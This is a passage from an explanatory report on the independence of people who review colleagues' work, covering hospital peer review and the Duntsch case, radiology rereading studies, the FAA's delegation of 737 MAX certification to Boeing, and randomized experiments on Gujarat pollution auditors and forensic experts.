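Many hospitals have never reported anyone. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that about 75% made no report between September 1990 and the end of 1993. Almost half still hadn't by December 2007, according to Public Citizen's *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*. Gothamist's *She felt ‘like a human septic tank.’* (2023) cites a federal figure of roughly 45% that had made no report after 33 years. The Dallas television station WFAA found that two in three Texas hospitals had never made one.

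The American Hospital Association told Good Morning America that the number of reports doesn't indicate whether patients are at risk, which is a reasonable point about small hospitals. If one doctor in 1,000 deserved a report each year, a hospital with 30 doctors would have a 37% chance of having nobody to report in 33 years, while a hospital with 300 doctors would almost certainly have somebody. Singh also finds in *National Practitioner Data Bank* that a hospital's size, location and management structure help explain how much it reports. The 45% therefore probably includes many small hospitals with little to report, as well as larger ones that withheld reports.

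Hospitals can avoid a report by keeping a suspension to 30 days or less. It is less clear whether they must report a doctor who resigns to avoid an investigation. The law firm Hall Render (2019) reads the Act as requiring a report only if the hospital agreed not to investigate in return for the resignation, but under NPDB guidance hospitals must report resignations "to avoid investigation". Robert Oshel, a former associate director of the Data Bank, told Gothamist that hospital staff sometimes warn doctors to resign before an investigation starts. He said no ethical hospital does this, "but it happens a lot".

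Gothamist's investigation of the gynaecologist Thomas Byrne has examples of both. In 2004 an Oklahoma hospital suspended some of his privileges, then told him in writing that there was nothing to report because it had resolved the matter within 30 days. At his next Oklahoma hospital, the medical director kept a file on Byrne's cases in a desk drawer and ran what he called an "informal investigation". After another patient was injured, he wrote to Byrne confirming that Byrne had "voluntarily" given up the privilege to perform one type of hysterectomy. According to Gothamist, that word meant the hospital didn't have to report him. The Data Bank might require a report today, because its guidance defines an investigation broadly, whatever the hospital calls it.

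Enforcement is weak. The federal agency that runs the Data Bank typically acts when a hospital or whistleblower alerts it to a problem. It can then publish a hospital's name and force it to report, and the hospital risks losing the Act's protection from damages. According to OR Manager, hospitals now have to attest that they have submitted everything when they renew their registration, but this relies on the hospitals' own word.

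Confusion and poor record-keeping can prevent or delay reports about clinicians, just as financial self-interest can. *Veterans Health Care* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined records on 104 doctors and other clinicians whose care had raised concerns at five government hospitals for veterans. In seven cases, the hospital never started the process of deciding whether to report the clinician to the Data Bank or a state licensing board. Officials said they had misread the policy or could give no reason. At least 18 of the 28 reports to licensing boards took longer than the suggested 100 days, and one took 763. The five hospitals aren't a representative sample.

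### Christopher Duntsch

The neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch operated on 37 patients in the Dallas area in about two years. ProPublica reports that 33 of them were injured and two died in hospital. In 2011 Baylor Regional Medical Center at Plano gave him privileges and a $600,000 advance. His former supervisors, including a family friend who had invested in his company, had recommended him warmly. Prosecutors later found records of fewer than 100 operations during his training. A neurosurgery resident normally does about 1,000.

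Other surgeons noticed the problem almost at once. In December 2011 Mark Hoyle, while assisting Duntsch, either grabbed his scalpel or blocked the incision, then left the room and vowed never to work with him again. Two weeks later another surgeon, Randall Kirby, offered to take over an operation, but Duntsch refused. In February 2012 a patient woke up unable to move from the neck down. The hospital ordered a drug test and let Duntsch return after three weeks, with instructions to stick to relatively minor procedures, but his next patient bled to death.

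The hospital then reviewed his cases and decided that he had to leave. In April 2012 it let him resign and gave him a letter, negotiated by lawyers, stating that all areas of concern "have been closed" and that the hospital had never restricted or suspended his privileges. It didn't report him to the Data Bank or the state medical board.

ProPublica writes that the hospital had no obligation to report him to the Data Bank, because he left voluntarily and his leave had lasted less than 31 days. That is doubtful under the current guidance, which makes a resignation during an investigation reportable however short the suspension was. A targeted review of one surgeon's cases counts as an investigation until the hospital takes final action or formally closes the review. Whether the hospital had to report him therefore depends largely on whether it had closed its review before he resigned, and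 the letter would help it argue that it had. The guidance may also have been less explicit in 2012.

Dallas Medical Center gave Duntsch temporary privileges that July, before it had finished checking his references. Within days he had fatally injured one patient and left another needing a wheelchair. This hospital also let him resign without reporting him. The first Data Bank report came in January 2013, from a hospital that had refused him privileges six months earlier, but another hospital took him on anyway. The medical board suspended his licence in June 2013, after complaints from Kirby and other doctors. Texas fined Baylor-Plano $100,000 in 2014 over its failure to report him, but withdrew the penalty a year later and wouldn't explain why. In 2017 a court sentenced Duntsch to life in prison.

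Duntsch's errors were unusually obvious. Hoyle and Kirby could see that the operations were going wrong, so more training or time for reviewers would have added little. Baylor-Plano eventually acted on what it knew, but in a way that protected only its own patients. A lawyer for 14 of Duntsch's patients said hospitals fear that a surgeon who can't find work will sue them for lost income, perhaps $2 million a year. The 1986 Act would probably have protected Baylor-Plano from damages for an honest report, but not from the cost of a long lawsuit like Poliner's.

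### How often reviewers agree

Most cases are much less clear, and even impartial reviewers often disagree about them. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 physicians rated 319 cases for adverse events, meaning harm caused by medical care. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

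Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The 30 physicians had a kappa of 0.28. If two reviewers with that kappa each criticised 20% of cases, they would agree on about 77% of all cases. But when one of them criticised a case, the other would also criticise it only 42% of the time. *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* reports lower agreement among 21 radiologists who graded colleagues' possible mistakes. Their kappa was 0.11 on a standard four-point scale, and 0.20 when the researchers reduced the scale to two categories.

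Averaging several reviewers' ratings improves reliability. If their mistakes are independent and kappa is a fair measure of one reviewer's reliability, the average of n reviewers has a reliability of nκ / (1 + (n − 1)κ). With a kappa of 0.28, that is 0.54 for three reviewers and 0.80 for ten. But if the reviewers are all friends of the surgeon, they may all be too lenient, and averaging can't remove a shared bias. Low agreement between reviewers also makes bias hard to prove, because a hospital can defend almost any verdict on a borderline case as an honest opinion.

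### Open, blinded and outside rereading

Radiology offers some of the best evidence on reviewers' accuracy, because a second doctor can look at the same image. In RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's review program, a radiologist reading a new scan also looks at the patient's earlier scan and scores a colleague's report on it. A score of 1 means agreement, and a 4 means the colleague missed something a radiologist should almost always catch. PSQH's *Radiology* criticises the program because reviewers pick their own cases and know whose work they are scoring.

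O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013), in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, fixed the first of these problems by having software pick cases at random. Ten radiologists at a large Canadian practice scored 1,705 of their colleagues' reports and found significant errors (scores of 3 or 4) in 0.6%. *Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program* covers 29,044 reviews by 66 radiologists and reports a rate of 0.42%.

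Outside reviewers have found far more errors. In *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (Merritt and Baram-Clothier, 2013), a panel of academic radiologists reread more than 12,600 randomly selected examinations by 42 radiologists. The panel found significant errors in 3.5%, which Merritt and Baram-Clothier put at up to ten times the RADPEER rate. But the foundation that ran the panel carries out external reviews, so it had an interest in this result. The panel also reviewed a different mix of scans from the Canadian pilot, which left out CT and MRI. The panel's highest error rates were in body imaging and neuroradiology, which rely heavily on both.

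Leniency probably explains some of the gap. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reviewers gave reports a 1, meaning they agreed, but wrote criticisms that deserved a 2. The reviewers in O'Keeffe and colleagues' own study skipped 24% of the cases the software assigned, and one reviewer skipped 74%.

An outside reviewer doesn't work with the person under review, and may also not know what the first reader concluded. Either difference could affect the review, but the effect of hiding the first reader's conclusion (blinding) can be tested separately from that of employment. In pooled studies of CT scans, second readers found major discrepancies in 12.1% of scans when the first reading was hidden (five studies) and 2.0% when it wasn't (43 studies). This suggests that blinding has a large effect, but the studies covered different hospitals and patients, and with only five blinded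 studies, the true rate with blinding could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 29%.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and open reading within one public program. Two readers looked at the mammograms of each of 1.1 million English women, and for about a third of the women, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if blinded and 33.0% if not. When the first reader saw no need for a recall, blinding made almost no difference. In first-time screenings, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of these women either way.

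Overall, the centres found cancer in 0.88% of women when the second reader was blinded and 0.86% when not, a difference that could easily be chance. Cooper and colleagues didn't assign blinding at random, and first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, so other differences between centres may have affected the results. A Dutch study they cite found a larger benefit, with double reading catching 83% of cancers when blinded and 76% when not. The Dutch program had no further review to settle disagreements, so its result may not apply in England.

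An error missed in peer review often resembles the English mammogram cases in which the first reader saw nothing wrong. In those cases, hiding the first reader's conclusion from the second reader made little difference. But the mammogram readers weren't grading each other. A RADPEER reviewer knows the colleague's name and knows that a bad score will count against that colleague, so hiding the name might help more than hiding the conclusion. Some review software now hides names, though people in a small department may still recognise each other's work.

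The effect of outside employment is harder to isolate, because outside readers are often more specialised too. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* separates second readings by doctors with similar expertise from those by subspecialists, who often work at referral hospitals. *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams*, published in November 2025, cites earlier studies in which emergency radiologists disagreed with up to nearly 20% of reports on trauma patients. They may have disagreed more often because they worked elsewhere, or because they knew more about trauma. Nobody appears to have separated the two effects, which would require sending the same scans to equally qualified inside and outside readers and hiding the original report and the name of the doctor who wrote it from half of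 each group.

### Learning instead of scores

Internal review has advantages. Colleagues may know that a patient was unusually frail or that equipment had failed, even if the record barely mentions it. State laws generally keep committee records out of malpractice trials so that doctors can speak frankly. Most doctors who make a mistake are nothing like Duntsch and need advice more than punishment.

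Some radiology departments have therefore adopted "peer learning", in which radiologists share instructive mistakes and discuss them without scoring the person who made them. This makes it easier for reviewers to point out mistakes, so they should report more of them. The evidence so far is mostly about what doctors think of such programs. The Canadian pilot combined scores with case discussions. In its survey of 57 radiologists, 88% found the reviews worthwhile, and 26% said a review had prompted them to read up on a subject or take further training. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the radiologists made fewer mistakes afterwards.

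Without individual scores, a hospital also can't easily tell whether one radiologist makes many more errors than the others. Merritt and Baram-Clothier found individual error rates from less than 1% to more than 7%. A hospital that adopts peer learning still needs another way to find the doctors with the highest error rates.

### Who chooses the outside doctor

A hospital can hire an outside reviewer when its own doctors have a conflict of interest or lack the right expertise. This removes most of the pressure from friendship and referrals. But the hospital or its lawyer usually chooses the reviewer, pays the fee and selects the records. A reviewer who wants more work has a reason to please the hospital, much like an expert hired by one side in court. The hospital could pick a lenient reviewer for a profitable surgeon and a harsh one for a doctor it wants to remove. No study appears to have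 compared reviewers chosen by hospitals with reviewers assigned by someone else.

Veterans' hospitals have a stricter rule. After a summary suspension, three external clinicians, usually from the same specialty, must examine the doctor's records. But these clinicians may still work for the same employer. Officials told GAO that reviewers do this on top of their clinical work and that the hours don't count towards the veterans' health system's productivity goals, which suggests that many are its own doctors from other hospitals. Officials also struggled to find qualified reviewers with enough time. Of 23 reviews that followed a suspension, only two finished within the suggested 30 days.

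A private hospital that suspends a surgeon for more than 30 days while waiting for an outside opinion must report the surgeon to the Data Bank before getting that opinion. If it then lifts the suspension because the reviewers found nothing wrong, it must void the report. The hospital can avoid both steps with a quick internal review, or by letting the surgeon resign before an investigation begins.

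## Boeing engineers who certify Boeing aircraft for the regulator

Before an American manufacturer can sell a new type of airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that the design meets its safety rules. The manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. Like hospital doctors, they review their colleagues' work, but they do so on the government's behalf, and the rules require them to act independently of the company during the review. The company still pays and promotes them. Boeing's experience with the 737 MAX is therefore good evidence on whether a formal duty to the public is enough to protect a reviewer whose career depends on the employer.

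### How the FAA delegates certification

For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which gives the authority to the company instead. It works roughly like this:

1. The FAA authorises the company, which must follow a procedures manual that the agency has approved. Boeing has held an ODA since 2009.
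2. The company forms an "ODA unit" and chooses its members. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, it could appoint them with little FAA involvement.
3. For each new aircraft, the FAA decides which certification tasks to keep. It is supposed to delegate low-risk, well-understood work and keep whatever is new or critical to safety.
4. Boeing's designers produce tests and analyses to show that a part complies with the rules, and a unit member decides whether it does.
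5. The FAA reviews the unit's work, concentrating on the riskier parts, and issues a type certificate, which approves the design.

The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, a 2024 study that Congress ordered, explains that, as a safeguard, unit members are legally distinct from the company when they act for the FAA. Safety staff at AI companies generally lack this status. The company must also give unit members enough authority and protect them from interference and conflicting duties.

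In practice the FAA supervised unit members from a distance. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing had about 1,500 unit members. The FAA office that oversaw them had 24 engineers, or one for every 62 members, and some of those engineers were new to the job. Boeing managers and advisers also stood between unit members and the FAA's experts. This arrangement spared the agency many routine questions, but an international review that the FAA commissioned after the crashes found that it prevented members from raising concerns freely.

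The FAA can remove people who do the job badly, but it seldom does. In one case under the older system, it took more than three years to act on its concerns about an engineer. Still, a former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the older one kept people honest because they knew they would lose their livelihood if they stopped deciding as the FAA would.

### The 737 MAX and its flight-control software

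Two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, 189 on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and 157 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, which measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it.

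In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). It at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS but later delegated those too, even though it was supposed to check new features of that kind itself.

Several unit members knew about parts of the problem. In 2013 one of them approved a plan to describe MCAS outside Boeing as an addition to an older system called "speed trim". Someone at Boeing warned in an internal email that if the company emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Boeing told the committee in 2020 that the team had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS, but the committee points out that, according to the same record, Boeing would use the name only internally.

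In 2016 another unit member asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS kept activating, after a Boeing test pilot had struggled with it in flight. Boeing made minor changes but decided there was "no real requirement violation", and nobody told the FAA. A unit member also asked how a false sensor reading would affect MCAS, and colleagues largely dismissed the question. Other members knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. They didn't tell the FAA because no rule specifically required it.

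The FAA's own offices also failed to share information. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more power over the aircraft, but didn't update the certification plans or notify the FAA office that oversaw its ODA unit. FAA test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected their test flights, but they didn't tell the other offices. The FAA group responsible for pilot training let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual, and learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash.

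### Pressure or missing information

Official reports blame both pressure and missing information, but the evidence for missing information is more direct. Emails and test records show what Boeing's staff knew and when. Citing the international review, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concludes that FAA engineers with the full details would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls. Even an independent reviewer would have needed Boeing to disclose those details.

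The committee concludes that Boeing's unit members "were impaired from acting independently", and the international review found signs of undue pressure. Several unit members still raised concerns about MCAS, but these went no further because colleagues explained them away. Part of the trouble was that their job was to decide whether a design met the FAA's requirements, and a design can meet every written requirement and still be dangerous. In terms of the earlier model of the reviewer's choice, they had noticed that something was wrong but had no clear ground in the rules for objecting.

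The two explanations are hard to separate completely. A unit member who worries about upsetting a manager has a motive to read the requirements narrowly, and the 2013 email shows that Boeing had a commercial reason to keep MCAS from looking new.

Government employees also came under pressure. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had wanted Boeing to enclose the lithium batteries of the earlier 787 in a steel container in case they caught fire. FAA managers didn't support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's ODA unit, which decided that a container was unnecessary. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the aircraft and then required a container. Collins's account suggests that employing reviewers outside the company may not be enough to keep a review independent if their managers want to please the company.

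### What unit members and FAA staff said in surveys

Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, when certification of the MAX was nearly complete, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. The FAA hired the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, to survey its own aviation safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020. Of the 7,147 eligible staff, 1,814 took part.

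| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing unit members, 2016 | Perceived potential "undue pressure" | 39% |
| Boeing unit members, 2016 | Worried about consequences if they reported such pressure | 29% |
| FAA aircraft certification staff, 2019–20 | Outside pressure, such as from industry, gets in the way of safety decisions | 56% |
| FAA aircraft certification staff, 2019–20 | The FAA doesn't delegate certification work appropriately | 54% |
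| All FAA aviation safety staff, 2019–20 | Don't report safety concerns because they expect no action | 49% |

The 39% figure comes from Boeing's own survey, conducted before either crash. Two former leaders of the MAX program told the committee that they knew about the result but didn't consider undue pressure a significant problem. The committee writes in one place that these unit members "had experienced" undue pressure, and in another that they perceived "potential" pressure, which is a weaker claim. Under either wording, the figure doesn't measure how often anyone approved something unsafe as a result.

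Only a quarter of the staff responded, so the FAA's figures may exaggerate the problem if unhappy employees were more likely to respond. Other results from the same survey were more favorable, with 69% of respondents comfortable reporting safety concerns and 71% believing their immediate manager supported safety.

A formal duty should still make a difference. In the earlier model, the ratio k/(m − k) determines how strong the evidence must be before the employee objects, where k is the employee's loss from an objection and m the loss from a missed error. If k is half of m, the ratio is 1. Suppose that a duty to the FAA, along with the risk of losing the appointment, doubles m. The ratio falls to one third, so the employee will object on weaker evidence. But if Boeing's managers also double k, for instance by blocking a promotion, the ratio returns to 1, cancelling the duty's effect. Because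 the FAA so rarely removes anyone, m depends mostly on the employee's conscience.

### The case for delegation

The FAA would struggle to certify aircraft without the manufacturers, because their engineers know the products best and aircraft keep getting more complex. Aviation authorities in other countries also delegate certification work. One FAA employee wrote in the survey that it was "a challenge to be an equal match with Boeing" in meetings. An independent inspector who knows much less could miss more errors than an expert with a conflict of interest. The MAX case partly supports this argument, because Boeing's own people noticed the warning signs.

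Supporters can also cite the safety record, which the DOT Office of Inspector General, the US transport department's watchdog, calls historically excellent. In 2019 the FAA's acting head cited one death in 10 years, in over 90 million flights carrying seven billion passengers. That figure covers only American airlines, so it leaves out both MAX crashes. It also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, and the FAA had approved many of the aircraft in service before Boeing's ODA unit existed. The record shows that delegation can coexist with very safe flying, but it is weak evidence of how many design errors unit members miss.

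Rechecking randomly chosen findings, some made by unit members and some by FAA engineers, would be more informative. The FAA's checks fell well short of that. In 2015 the inspector general found that they often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors.

In February 2017, unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors objected to a plan to cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60% and rely more on later audits. They wanted FAA engineers to keep checking designs before approval, a more modest demand than ending delegation. They argued that expecting a profit-seeking company always to reach the right finding "contradicts human nature". The FAA approved the MAX the following month.

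### The 2020 reform law

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve new unit members, company supervisors may not interfere with their work, and members can contact the agency directly. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that can control an aircraft without a command from the pilots, so a company could no longer lawfully withhold the details of a system like MCAS from the agency.

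These changes address both explanations for the MAX failures. Disclosure and direct contact give the FAA more information, while the ban on interference should reduce k. But the company still chooses the candidates, pays them and decides their promotions. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing* (Gates, 2021) reports that two months after the law passed, the inspector general still found weaknesses in the FAA's own guidance and processes.

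In 2021 Boeing separated the administration of its ODA unit from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson whom unit members could consult about problems at work.

### What the 2024 expert panel found

The 2020 law also set up the expert panel, which studied Boeing from March 2023 to February 2024. It read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, examined seven surveys and carried out over 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA. In its report to the FAA, the panel credited Boeing's reorganisation with reducing the opportunities for interference and retaliation. It warned that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings used to decide who is put on unpaid leave first.

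Some unit members told the panel that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or gave them assignments they hadn't asked for. Some engineers in the unit officially had new supervisors but still reported to their old ones. Unit engineers' company supervisors, who influenced their pay and careers, also took part in the annual audits of their work for the FAA. Managers who handled pay and discipline could end up investigating safety reports from their own staff. Employees doubted that Boeing's reporting system, Speak Up, was anonymous, and preferred to go to their managers.

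These findings don't measure how common retaliation was, because the panel gave examples without counting them. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. Boeing also gave the panel no figures on whether its reforms were working.

Product safety accounted for only about 4% of Boeing executives' annual incentive award for 2022. Unit members were not paid this way for their individual findings, but they work under schedules and budgets that executives set.

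The panel also found problems at the FAA. Agency staff said FAA managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled the FAA's oversight team and the unit members without consulting them. The panel also criticised FAA employees for pressing unit members for information outside their delegated work, such as problems with suppliers, and recommended that the agency stop. The change would protect unit members from conflicting demands, but it could also close an informal channel of the kind that might have alerted the FAA to MCAS. Unit members therefore need to be free to volunteer such concerns, even if the FAA can't demand them.

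In a September 2024 statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, the FAA said it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

### Boeing in 2025 and 2026

The law has not ended direct pressure on unit members. In September 2025 the FAA proposed a $3.1 million penalty for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. It said that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft didn't comply. Given that finding, confusion about the rules can't explain the pressure. Boeing paid the penalty, which is less than the price of one aircraft. Ryan (2026), in *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, reports that the payment wasn't made public at the time.

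The FAA has nevertheless been returning certification authority to Boeing. It stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates, which clear individual aircraft to fly, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the agency restored the authority in July 2026 after an eight-month safety review.

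In November 2026 the transport department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers. According to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens* (2026), the reasons include recent reports of shortcomings and the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air in January 2024.

Boeing is also planning layoffs. Its engineers' union says the company won't rule out exceeding its 5% target, according to Australian Aviation's *Boeing silent on additional layoffs as watchdog launches new probe* (2026). A unit member who expects layoffs has more reason to worry about how a manager will rank them, though there is no sign that Boeing is using the cuts to punish unit members.

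## Experiments that changed who chose and paid the reviewer

Reviewers who work for different employers usually see different cases, which makes it hard to tell how much the employer matters. The outside radiologists who found far more errors than colleagues had, for example, also read a different mix of scans. Differences in cases can even make strict reviewers look lenient. If only clean factories hired strict pollution inspectors, those inspectors would report less pollution than lenient ones.

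American courts can confine some sex offenders after their sentences end, and each side may hire an expert to score how dangerous the offender is. In 23 Texas trials, the prosecution's experts scored the same offenders about one standard deviation higher than the defence's experts did, as Short recounts in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (2024). Lawyers may choose experts who already favour their side, or experts may come to favour the side that hired them, as Murrie and Boccaccini explain in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2014). A court could solve the first problem by choosing the experts itself. But if working for one side changes an expert's judgement, even an expert assigned to that side at random will be biased. To separate the two explanations, an experiment must assign experts to sides at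 random.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, began requiring environmental audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. Most of these plants hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney smoke, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could ban firms for false reports and close plants that broke pollution limits.

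Auditors, plants and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the numbers. An audit firm that insisted on real readings would have had to raise its price, and its clients would have been less happy with the report.

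Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a new system at 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 plants under the new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
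| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Back-checks | None announced | A random 20% of readings, without warning to the plant |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit |

Staff from engineering colleges did the back-checks. They measured the same pollutants at the same outlets, typically about 10 days after the auditor, and their colleges never audited this class of plant. In the second year, their readings also determined the auditors' pay. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

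gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

They then averaged the gaps, giving water and air equal weight. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. This was contingent pay, but it rewarded auditors for how closely they matched an independent measurement, whether or not they found a violation.

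### Readings just below the legal limit

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old system, without telling the auditors or the regulator. They could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The table gives approximate shares for all pollutants combined, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

| | Old system: auditors | Old system: back-checks | New system: auditors | New system: back-checks |
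|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

Under the old system, 44% of the back-check readings were above the limit, but only about 15% of the auditors' readings were. If every violation the auditors reported was real, they missed about 65% of violations. Under the new system, the same calculation gives 14%. A plant's emissions change from week to week, so individual readings can differ, but that wouldn't make the auditors' readings so much lower on average.

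The pattern was most obvious for soot and dust in chimney smoke. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of back-checks. Plants cleaning their smoke just enough to comply would not explain this, because the back-check readings were spread widely, with 59% above the limit. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors reported. An auditor who only wanted to please the plant would have had no reason to hide those, so some auditors were probably writing down a plausible number without measuring anything. The new system reduced the share of auditors' readings in that range to 39%, still well above the 14% in the back-checks.

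Some audit firms worked under both systems, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Across the two years, the same firm reported a reading as within the limit about 18 percentage points less often under the new system. This is strong evidence that the new system changed how auditors behaved, and didn't simply attract more honest ones. Comparing the same firms' readings directly with back-checks also suggests this, but that comparison uses far fewer readings and is less certain.

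Plants under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because of a fall in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. These plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than 10 times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also affect the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

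### Which of the changes mattered

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed, or whether paying auditors from a central pool would have worked without back-checks, or back-checks would have worked while plants still chose their auditors. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant that chose its own auditor could still look for a lenient one, even if somebody else paid, and an auditor whom nobody checked could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

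Pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started, while reported pollution at the other plants stayed flat. The timing suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate, but nobody assigned them at random, and something else might have changed at the start of the year. Duflo and colleagues interpret the first-year decline as a sign that plants were cleaning up. It could also mean that auditors relaxed once they saw that inaccurate reports had no consequences.

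The evidence on back-checks is weaker. When the colleges began their surprise visits to plants under the old system, audit firms that had recently had a client checked became more accurate at those plants too, perhaps because they realised those plants could also be checked. Few auditors could have afforded to take real samples at the old fee, but the higher fee probably wasn't enough on its own. Taking real samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the average fee rose by only 21,000, so many auditors would have earned more by inventing the readings.

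About 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year, but the main results changed little when the researchers adjusted for differences between plants that did and didn't submit reports. The back-checked plants under the old system weren't a purely random sample, because the researchers favoured plants whose auditors worked under both systems. Two years may also be too short to find out whether back-checkers would eventually collude with the auditors.

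The results convinced the regulator to change its rules in January 2015 so that auditors would be randomly assigned and their work double-checked, according to 3ie, the research funder that supported the study. The funder's account doesn't mention payment from a central pool.

### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

The Gujarat auditors had an obvious financial reason to lie. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested whether reviewers become biased when nobody asks for a particular answer and their fee doesn't depend on what they conclude.

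Researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tools for assessing sex offenders, in return for some paid consulting a few weeks later. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 signed up and 108 came back. Each met for about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence, and talked about the case from that side's point of view. The experts were then paid $400 to score people they thought were offenders in a large legal case. In fact, the researchers had assigned the sides at random and given everybody the same files. Only four of the 108 guessed that they had been deceived.

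With one of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), the expert rates personality traits such as lack of remorse and gives a score out of 40. On the three main files, experts who believed they were working for the prosecution scored the offender about three points higher on average than those who believed they were working for the defence. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if they were facing each other in court. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher. Normal variation between experts would produce that result in less than 3% of pairs.

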